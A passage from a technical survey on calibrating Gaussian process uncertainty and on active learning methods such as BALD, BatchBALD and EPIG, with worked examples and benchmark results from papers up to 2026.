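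Pion and Vazquez tested several methods of this kind on exact readings of six benchmark functions, with a Matérn-5/2 kernel and 20 readings per input dimension. Jackknife+ is a conformal method that saves computation by reusing leave-one-out predictions. Their own method, BCR-GP, keeps the predicted mean and replaces the Gaussian with a distribution whose width and tails they fit to the leave-one-out errors. BCR-GP does not guarantee coverage, but it gives a smooth distribution that can be used to choose the next measurement. The table gives the coverage of 95% intervals over 4,000 test inputs, averaged over 100 repetitions.

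| Function (inputs) | Plain Gaussian process | Jackknife+ | BCR-GP | Width of jackknife+ intervals relative to plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein–Price (2) | 88% | 93% | 93% | 1.60 |
| Ackley (4) | 93% | 93% | 95% | 1.00 |
| Hartmann (3) | 95% | 94% | 96% | 0.99 |
| Dixon–Price (4) | 92% | 93% | 94% | 1.06 |
| Rosenbrock (6) | 91% | 93% | 94% | 1.07 |
| Branin (2) | 100% | 95% | 97% | 0.58 |

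The plain Matérn model's intervals were too narrow on some functions and too wide on others, so no fixed widening would have corrected them. Jackknife+ widened the Goldstein–Price intervals by 60% and narrowed the Branin intervals by 42%.

The conformal coverage is often 93% rather than 95% because Pion and Vazquez fitted the hyperparameters to the same data they used for ranking. The new point took no part in the fit, so the ranking argument no longer holds exactly. Fitting on one part of the data and ranking on the rest makes the argument exact again but leaves fewer readings for each step. On a Hartmann function with six inputs and 60 readings, an even split raised the prediction error of their conformal method from 0.30 to 1.03. With about 120 readings or more, the coverage was nearly the same with and without a split.

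The guarantee is also an average over datasets and inputs, so the intervals can still miss a narrow spike nearly every time. It requires the new point to come from the same distribution as the measured ones, so it doesn't cover predictions in the unsampled part of Karvonen and Oates's square.

### Scoring the averaged prediction

The usual posterior can be a poor summary when no single function explains the data. It is the distribution Q over functions that minimises

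−Σᵢ average over Q of log p(yᵢ | f) + KL(Q ‖ prior)

Each function gets its own score, and with enough data Q settles on the single best one. Lau and colleagues instead take the average before the logarithm, which gives what they call a predictively oriented posterior:

−Σᵢ log [average over Q of p(yᵢ | f)] + KL(Q ‖ prior)

Suppose half the readings at an input are 1 and half are −1, and the noise standard deviation is 0.5. One Q puts all its probability on f = 0, and another splits it evenly between f = 1 and f = −1. Without a shared constant, the usual score per reading is −2 for f = 0 and −4 for the split, so f = 0 scores higher although no reading is near zero. With the average over Q inside the logarithm, f = 0 still scores −2, but the split scores higher, at −0.69.

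The resulting predictions are usually not Gaussian, so Lau and colleagues compute them by simulating many copies of the function, with different copies fitting different readings. They choose the noise variance on held-out data, because otherwise it can shrink to zero. On traffic data from sensors on San Jose freeways, the average log score improved from 1.13 to 1.00 with 200 training sensors and from 1.11 to 0.89 with 275. It also improved on most of the eight smaller UCI datasets and on all eight larger ones, including Protein, where it fell from 1.06 to 0.64.

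All the UCI models used a squared-exponential kernel, so some of the gain may come from compensating for that choice, and a Matérn kernel might have captured part of it with far less computation. The scores also don't directly measure coverage. When the model is correct, Lau and colleagues recommend the standard Gaussian process, which their method approaches as the data grow.

### Error from approximate computation

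Large datasets add another source of error, because the variance is then approximated. A product-of-experts model, for example, divides the data among many small Gaussian processes and combines their predictions. In *Information-Based Calibration of Uncertainty Quantification in Product-of-Experts Gaussian Process Models*, Ong, Barucca and colleagues (2026) explain that each small model's variance is too large because it is trained on only part of the data. The combined precision is a weighted average of the separate precisions, so combining the models does not correct this. If the two readings at 0 and 1 go to separate models, both models and their combination give a variance of 0.292 at the midpoint, while the exact value is 0.087. Ong and colleagues shrink the variances using the information gain, which improved a calibration error by 12.0% and the log score by 2.3% on average across four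 synthetic functions and six datasets.

Computation-aware Gaussian processes, which Wenger and colleagues introduced in 2022, put the computational error into the variance itself. Hegde, Adil and Cockayne (2025) explain the method in *Calibrated Computation-Aware Gaussian Processes*. The predicted mean is k∗ᵀα, where α = A⁻¹y takes about n³ operations to find exactly. An iterative solver stops after m steps, so α remains uncertain. Before any steps, α has covariance A⁻¹, which follows from the model because y has covariance A. Each step reveals one weighted sum of the readings, and after m steps the covariance of α is A⁻¹ − D, where

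D = S(SᵀAS)⁻¹Sᵀ

and the columns of S hold the weights. Adding the solver's uncertainty to the ordinary predictive variance gives

k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀA⁻¹k∗ + k∗ᵀ(A⁻¹ − D)k∗ = k(x∗, x∗) − k∗ᵀDk∗

The inverse, which is slow to compute, cancels and leaves a quantity that the solver has already computed. In the two-reading example, one step that uses only the reading at 0 gives a variance of 0.292 at the midpoint, of which 0.087 comes from limited data and 0.205 from stopping early. One step that uses the sum of the two readings gives 0.087, because the prediction at the midpoint depends only on that sum.

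Most implementations use conjugate gradients, which reach a good prediction quickly. But the weights in that method depend on the readings, while the formula for D assumes weights fixed in advance, so the variance comes out too large. Hegde and colleagues prove that a calibrated solver gives calibrated predictions when the function is a draw from the prior. They use the Gauss–Seidel method, which updates one entry of α at a time using the latest values of the others.

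The calibration experiment used 1,000 functions drawn from a Matérn-3/2 prior and five solver steps. If the model is calibrated, the true values should fall evenly across the percentiles of its predictions. A statistical test detected no departure from this for Gauss–Seidel (p = 0.67) but a clear one for conjugate gradients (p = 0.008). Gauss–Seidel was also more accurate in the first few steps, though conjugate gradients later became more accurate. Gauss–Seidel has to run again for every new set of test inputs, so it suits problems with few test inputs.

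The theorem also requires that D not depend on the readings, so it does not cover hyperparameters fitted to the same data. Counting the solver's error accounts for the gap between a faster approximate calculation and the exact one, but the exact variance still depends on the kernel and its fitted lengthscale.

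## Active learning with Gaussian processes and deep kernels, 2017–2026

A wrong error bar does more harm when a model uses it to choose data, because the model collects data in the wrong places. Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD), a 2011 rule that queries inputs where plausible functions give confident but conflicting predictions, assumed a kernel suited to the inputs, hyperparameters fixed in advance and one query at a time. It also weighted all information about the function equally, whether or not anyone needed it. Most later work changes one of these features.

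### Dropout networks in place of the Gaussian process

Because standard kernels handle photographs poorly, Gal, Islam and Ghahramani (2017), in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data*, replaced the Gaussian process with a convolutional network that uses dropout. They left dropout on for prediction as well as training, so each pass switched off different units and gave a slightly different prediction. They treated the passes as approximate draws from the posterior over the network's weights and used them in place of the plausible functions in the BALD score, which is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the separate predictions.

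Suppose half of the passes give label 1 a probability of 90% and half give it 10%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each pass has an entropy of 0.47 bits, so the score is the difference, 0.53 bits.

The main test used MNIST digits. Each run started with 20 labelled images and added the ten highest-scoring images in each of 100 rounds. The table gives the number of images each rule needed, averaged over three runs. The variation ratios rule picks the images whose most probable class has the lowest probability.

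| Rule | Images for 10% error | Images for 5% error |
|---|---|---|
| Variation ratios | 120 | 295 |
| BALD | 145 | 335 |
| Maximum entropy | 165 | 355 |
| Standard deviation of the class probabilities | 230 | 695 |
| Random choice | 255 | 835 |

On MNIST, BALD needed 60% fewer labels than random choice to reach 5% error, but variation ratios, which has no term for label noise, needed even fewer. Most MNIST digits are legible, so there is little label noise for BALD to subtract. Houlsby and colleagues had seen the same on many of their real datasets in 2011.

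Dropout networks are still used for active learning. *Vendi Information Gain for Active Learning and its Application to Ecology* (2025) uses one as its classifier and reports that Gal and colleagues' approach outperformed both kernel methods and the same selection rules applied to a network without dropout.

### Batches and near-duplicates

Retraining a network after every label is slow and keeps the person labelling waiting, so Gal and colleagues chose the ten highest-scoring images at once. But those ten may all be informative about the same thing.

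For example, suppose a pool contains photograph A, a near-duplicate A′ and an unrelated photograph B. Half of the plausible functions give label 1 a probability of 90% for both A and A′, and the other half give it 10%. Independently, half give label 1 a probability of 80% for B, and the other half give it 20%. Scored separately, A and A′ get 0.53 bits each and B gets 0.28. Someone using these scores to choose two photographs to label would pick A and A′, expecting 1.06 bits in total.

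Kirsch, van Amersfoort and Gal (2019), in *BatchBALD*, score the batch as a whole:

gain = H[y₁, …, y_b] − sum over i of the average of H[yᵢ | function]

For A and A′, both labels are 1 with probability 0.41, both are 0 with probability 0.41, and each of the two mixed outcomes has probability 0.09. The joint entropy is 1.68 bits, of which 0.94 is noise, so the two labels together provide only 0.74 bits of information. A and B together provide 0.53 + 0.28 = 0.81 bits, so BatchBALD selects A and B.

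Gaussian process regression never needed this correction, because its formula for the information gained from a set of readings, ½ log |I + K/σₙ²|, already accounts for overlap between them. With a signal variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.1, one reading far from the data provides 1.20 nats. A second reading at the same input raises the total to 1.52 nats, while a second reading far from both the first and the data raises it to 2.40.

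For classification, the joint entropy is hard to compute because it covers every combination of labels, and a batch of ten images with ten classes has ten billion of them. Kirsch and colleagues add images to the batch one at a time, which has the same 63% guarantee as greedy sensor placement. They enumerate the combinations exactly for about the first four images, then estimate the entropy from 10,000 sampled combinations. In each dropout pass, they switch off the same units for every image. Otherwise, the predictions for A and A′ would vary independently between passes, and the joint entropy would not reflect their overlap.

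To test for redundancy, the BatchBALD paper used a version of MNIST with three slightly noisy copies of every training image. With batches of ten, BALD did worse than random choice on this dataset, while BatchBALD still did well. On ordinary MNIST, also with batches of ten, BatchBALD needed a median of 90 labels over six runs to reach 90% accuracy and 200 to reach 95%, while BALD needed 120 and 250. BatchBALD came close to the result of choosing one image at a time, the ideal case.

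Selecting large batches of points to label remained difficult. *Scalable Batch Acquisition for Deep Bayesian Active Learning* (Rubashevskii, Kotova and Panov, 2023) presents an approximation that takes less computation, especially for large batches, and tests it on image and text data, including CIFAR-100.

### Information about predictions

BALD measures information about the whole function or all the network's weights, including parts that will never affect a prediction anyone needs. If a clinic wants to classify chest scans and its pool also contains knee scans, BALD can choose knee scans for labeling. Maximum-variance sampling has the same problem in regression, where it wastes readings at the edge of the region.

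Bickford Smith and colleagues addressed this in 2023 with the expected predictive information gain (EPIG). It requires a distribution of target inputs x∗, the ones that need predictions. The score of a candidate x is the information that its label y would give about the label y∗ at a random target:

EPIG(x) = average over x∗ of (H[y∗] − average over y of H[y∗ | y])

*Test Distribution-Aware Active Learning* (2021) introduced the name EPIG but credits the criterion to MacKay (1992). For classification, Bickford Smith and colleagues show that maximising EPIG is the same as minimising the expected log loss on the target inputs after the new label is observed.

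For Gaussian process regression, the score has a simple form. A reading at x lowers the variance at x∗ by the same amount whatever its value, so the average over y disappears, as Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*, point out. Taking the difference between the two Gaussian entropies gives

EPIG(x) = average over x∗ of −½ log(1 − ρ²)

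where ρ is the posterior correlation between a noisy reading at x and one at x∗. A candidate scores well if its reading would correlate strongly with the readings at many targets.

The table uses the earlier example, with readings at 0 and 1 and nine target inputs spaced evenly from 0 to 4.

| Next reading at | Information about the function (nats) | EPIG (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
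| 2.5 | 1.14 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1.19 | 0.26 |
| 3.5 | 1.20 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 1.20 | 0.18 |

EPIG picks x = 3, as the average-variance rule did, while the information about the function is highest at the edge, x = 4.

Because EPIG depends only on a model's predictions, it also works for models with no explicit distribution over functions. *When, Where, How* (2026) applies it to tabular foundation models, which are pretrained networks that take a table of labelled examples as input and predict new labels without further training. The method adds a candidate to the table with each possible label in turn and measures how much the predictions for the target inputs change. The score is zero exactly when no possible label for the candidate would change those predictions.

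### Queries under uncertain hyperparameters

All these scores can mislead if the hyperparameters are wrong. In the two-reading example with values 1 and −1, someone who trusts too long a lengthscale would not take the midpoint reading that could correct that lengthscale.

Riis, Antunes and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Active Learning with Fully Bayesian Gaussian Processes*, keep a distribution over the lengthscale and the noise instead of a single value for each. Their first rule, Bayesian query-by-committee, selects points where the predicted means vary most across hyperparameters. Their second, query by a mixture of Gaussian processes, adds a term for the total uncertainty of the mixture. Across six standard simulators, the first rule found good hyperparameters fastest and reduced the negative marginal log likelihood by 41% on average relative to the baseline. The second gave the most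 accurate predictions, reducing the prediction error by 12%.

*Self-Correcting Bayesian Optimization through Bayesian Active Learning* (2023) points out that comparing only the means can miss a disagreement, and it compares whole predictive distributions so that differences in variance count too. In the two-reading example, with readings of 1 and −1, the predicted mean at the midpoint is zero for both lengthscales, so query-by-committee gives that point a score of zero. But the two lengthscales give variances of 0.087 and 0.887 there, so a reading would provide about 0.09 nats of information about the lengthscale.

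#### Choosing the first batch

Hvarfner and colleagues consider the start of an experiment, when the hyperparameters are least certain. Many laboratories and online experiments can run dozens of trials at once, but only for a few rounds. Experimenters usually choose the first round's trials with a Sobol sequence, a standard list of points that covers a region more evenly than random points do.

An even spread is a poor way to learn lengthscales. Two trials that differ in only one input give direct evidence about that input's lengthscale, while trials that differ in every input give mixed evidence about all of them. BALD with the hyperparameters as its targets therefore lines its queries up along the axes, and repeats a query at the same point when the noise variance is uncertain. But it leaves large parts of the region empty. Hvarfner and colleagues add the two goals together:

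score = EPIG + β × (information about the hyperparameters)

With β = 1, this is the joint information about the predictions and the hyperparameters. They found that the two terms often have very different sizes, so they set β to the information the hyperparameters carry about the predictions. If the lengthscales hardly affect the predictions, the score puts little weight on learning them.

They tested the method, called HIPE, with four batches of 16 noisy trials on tasks with 6 to 12 inputs, some of which had no effect. HIPE consistently ranked in the top two for both squared error and log score. BALD had good log scores but large errors, while minimising the average variance gave small errors but poor log scores. Random and evenly spread designs did much worse.

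HIPE's advantage was less consistent in tuning a support vector machine with 20 or 40 hyperparameters, only two of which mattered much. Its result was average with 20 and narrowly the best with 40, although it identified the two important hyperparameters much more clearly than a Sobol design did. The best settings lay near the edge of the search region, where HIPE does not naturally place its first trials.

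#### Disagreement between kernels

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning Through Kernel Diversity*, fit three Gaussian processes, with squared-exponential, Matérn-3/2 and Matérn-5/2 kernels, instead of sampling hyperparameters within one kernel family. They combine the models' predictions, weighting each by that model's marginal likelihood.

Their method, KENDO-AL, queries where the separate predictions differ most from the combined one. It measures the difference by the Hellinger distance, which for two Gaussians with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂ they compute as

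1 − √(2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)) × exp(−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / 4(σ₁² + σ₂²))

This is zero only if both the means and the standard deviations match, so it detects the disagreement at the midpoint that query-by-committee misses.

KENDO-AL had the best log score on all seven benchmarks, which had one to six inputs and were run 25 times each. It was also 7.6 to 26.9 times faster than the 2023 method, which samples hyperparameters. The comparison somewhat favours KENDO-AL because each competing method's score was averaged over the three kernels, including the unsuitable ones. Someone still has to choose the kernels for KENDO-AL, and disagreement between them cannot reveal an error they all share.

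### Boundary bias and queries that ignore the readings

Variance-based sampling still had two weaknesses from the 1990s. It tends to choose points near the boundary, and with fixed hyperparameters its choices don't depend on the measured values. Jarl, Scragg and Bånkestad (2026) tested the two weaknesses separately in *Correcting Boundary Bias and Observation Independence in Bayesian Experimental Design*.

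They first removed the boundary by working on a sphere. There, choosing the point that gave the most information about the function performed within 1.7% of farthest-point sampling, which picks the location farthest from all existing measurements. EPIG and the average-variance rule did no better. Refitting the lengthscale in every round changed little, because a single lengthscale cannot give some regions finer resolution than others. All these methods did much better than random sampling.

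The maximum-information rule placed 56–58% of its points within 0.05 of the boundary on a square and 84–99% on a cube, compared with 20% and 27% for a Sobol sequence. Points near a corner are less useful because, in D dimensions, only a fraction 2⁻ᴰ of their neighbourhood lies inside the region. On four test functions, the rule did 1.8 to 12.6 percentage points worse than the Sobol sequence, which is fixed before any measurement.

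To correct for the boundary, Jarl and colleagues calculate the average variance at each location over many evenly spread designs. This average is higher near the boundary than at the centre, so they reduce the score near the boundary by the same ratio. The calculation does not depend on the measured values, so they can do it once in advance. Their method therefore needs 100 to 1,000 times less computation per round than EPIG, which also avoids the boundary but has to average over the region every time.

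#### Measuring more where the function is steep

To make the queries depend on the readings, they ask how to spread N points when each prediction copies the nearest measurement:

1. If the points have density p near some location, the distance to the nearest one is proportional to (Np)^(−1/D).
2. The squared error there is about the squared slope of the function times the squared distance, which is proportional to slope² × p^(−2/D).
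3. Minimising the total error over the region, with the density adding up to 1, gives a density proportional to slope^(2D/(D+2)).

With two inputs, a region twice as steep should get twice as many points. The true slope is unknown, so the method uses the slope of the posterior mean plus a constant. The constant keeps some measurements in regions that look flat only because nobody has measured them. The method then stretches the coordinates in the steep regions and applies the kernel to the stretched coordinates, much as a deep kernel applies one to a network's features. An error in this stretched kernel cannot distort the predictions or their error bars, because the method uses it only to choose points.

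The table shows the reduction in error relative to farthest-point sampling, accumulated over 200 measurements. The last column uses a stretching fitted by marginal likelihood instead of theirs.

| Function (inputs) | Boundary correction | Correction and stretching by slope | Correction and fitted stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gramacy–Lee (2) | 7.4% | 44.5% | 33.9% |
| Beale (2) | 18.9% | 41.6% | 21.2% |
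| Hartmann (3) | 9.9% | 17.1% | 4.8% |
| Power-plant output (4) | 2.6% | 6.1% | 0.9% |
| Friedman (5) | 12.5% | 13.2% | 3.6% |
| Hartmann (6) | 6.7% | 6.8% | 6.0% |

The boundary correction helped on all 18 benchmarks. The stretching helped greatly with two inputs and hardly at all with six, where 200 points are too few to show where the function is steep. Fitting the stretching by marginal likelihood did worse than no stretching on 11 of the 18. The main score uses the nearest measured value as the prediction, as the derivation assumes, but the main conclusions also held when a Gaussian process made the predictions.

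#### Drifting sensors

The boundary problem is worse for sensors that move. *BALLAST* (Zhang, Astfalck and colleagues, 2026) studies where to release drifters, buoys that measure ocean currents while the currents carry them. The standard information gain counts only each drifter's first measurement, so maximizing it places drifters near the border, where many soon leave the region. In the paper's tests, this was consistently worse than releasing drifters at random.

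Their method draws 20 possible current fields from the posterior, simulates a drifter's path from each candidate location in each field, and scores all the measurements along the path. With currents from a detailed ocean simulator, it needed about two fewer drifters out of ten to match the accuracy of random release. With currents drawn from the Gaussian process itself, it needed about three fewer out of twenty, but a Sobol sequence did about as well unless the method knew the true hyperparameters.

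### Steering automated microscopes

Deep kernels are used in microscopy. An electron microscope can image a specimen's structure and record a spectrum at a chosen location, which shows how the material responds there. A Gaussian process with a deep kernel predicts the response at a location from the small image patch around it, and the mean and variance of the prediction are used to choose where to record the next spectrum. In *Building heterogeneous multistep workflows in automated microscopy*, Kalinin (2026) lists earlier experiments that used this approach on ferroelectric materials and metal nanoparticles.

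Kalinin's own study replays a stored dataset of nanoparticle images and spectra, so its simulated controller can choose only from measurements the real microscope had already recorded. It compares a deep kernel with a random forest, whose uncertainty is the disagreement between its decision trees, and with a convolutional network that uses dropout. Each simulated session had 150 units of time, about a third of which went to the starting measurements. In one set of sessions the controller looked for the strongest response, and in another it tried to learn the response across the whole specimen.

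The deep kernel predicted best when trained on the full dataset, but within a session the random forest had the lowest prediction error because it needed fewer spectra to become useful. The deep kernel was especially good at finding the strongest response when it chose the locations with the greatest uncertainty. A learned policy for dividing time between images and spectra had no overall advantage over simpler rules.

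The study also tested whether the deep kernel's variance tracked its progress. For both the deep kernel and the random forest, how much uncertainty fell after a new spectrum was only weakly associated with the drop in error on held-out locations. For the dropout network, the association was negative, so its uncertainty could fall as its predictions got worse. Kalinin notes that the deep kernel's variance treats the fitted network weights as certain, and that refitting them after each spectrum changes the features from which the variance is calculated. A steadily falling variance is therefore not a safe reason to end an experiment. The evidence comes from a single specimen, and the study does not rule out benefits that take several measurements to appear.

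### Asking people about their preferences

The preference kernel of 2011 lets BALD choose which two options to show a person next. Researchers have since used active learning to ask people about recommendations, fairness and the allocation of healthcare. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) tests whether active learning suits moral choices, such as which of two patients should receive a kidney.

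They simulated people who score each patient by a weighted sum of between 3 and 15 features, such as years on the waiting list. Each simulated person answered up to 50 comparisons, chosen by BALD with a Gaussian process, by Tong and Koller's rule of querying near the decision boundary, or at random. A linear classifier then learned the weights from the answers. Its score was the share of 1,000 new comparisons it predicted correctly, averaged over 50 people.

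Both active learning methods beat randomly chosen questions when preferences were stable and the model was correct. Keswani and colleagues then violated these assumptions one at a time.

- **Changing preferences.** Some people changed their weights partway through, for example by dropping every feature but the most important one. With five features and a change after ten questions, BALD overtook random questions again within about ten more. With ten features and a change after 20 or 30 questions, both active methods did no better than random, and sometimes worse, for the rest of the session.
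- **A wrong model.** If people decided by if-then rules instead of weighted sums, BALD was only marginally better than random with many features and no better with few. Its advantage also shrank as people relied on more information that the model did not have.
- **Noisy answers.** If the noise entered after the person had scored the two patients, BALD beat random questions even when the noise was large. If the weights themselves varied from one question to the next, it did no better than random at almost every noise level.

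The difference between the two kinds of noise probably comes from the preference kernel's assumption that the noise has the same size for every pair. This is true in the first case, but in the second the noise grows with the difference between the two patients. With a linear kernel, BALD tends to pick pairs of very different patients, because their outcome is the most uncertain, and in the second case these pairs also have the noisiest answers.

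Real people show some of these problems. Keswani and colleagues cite a study that asked participants about kidney allocation over ten daily sessions, repeating some questions. For certain comparisons, 10–18% of answers differed from the participant's usual choice, and many participants weighted the features differently from one session to the next.
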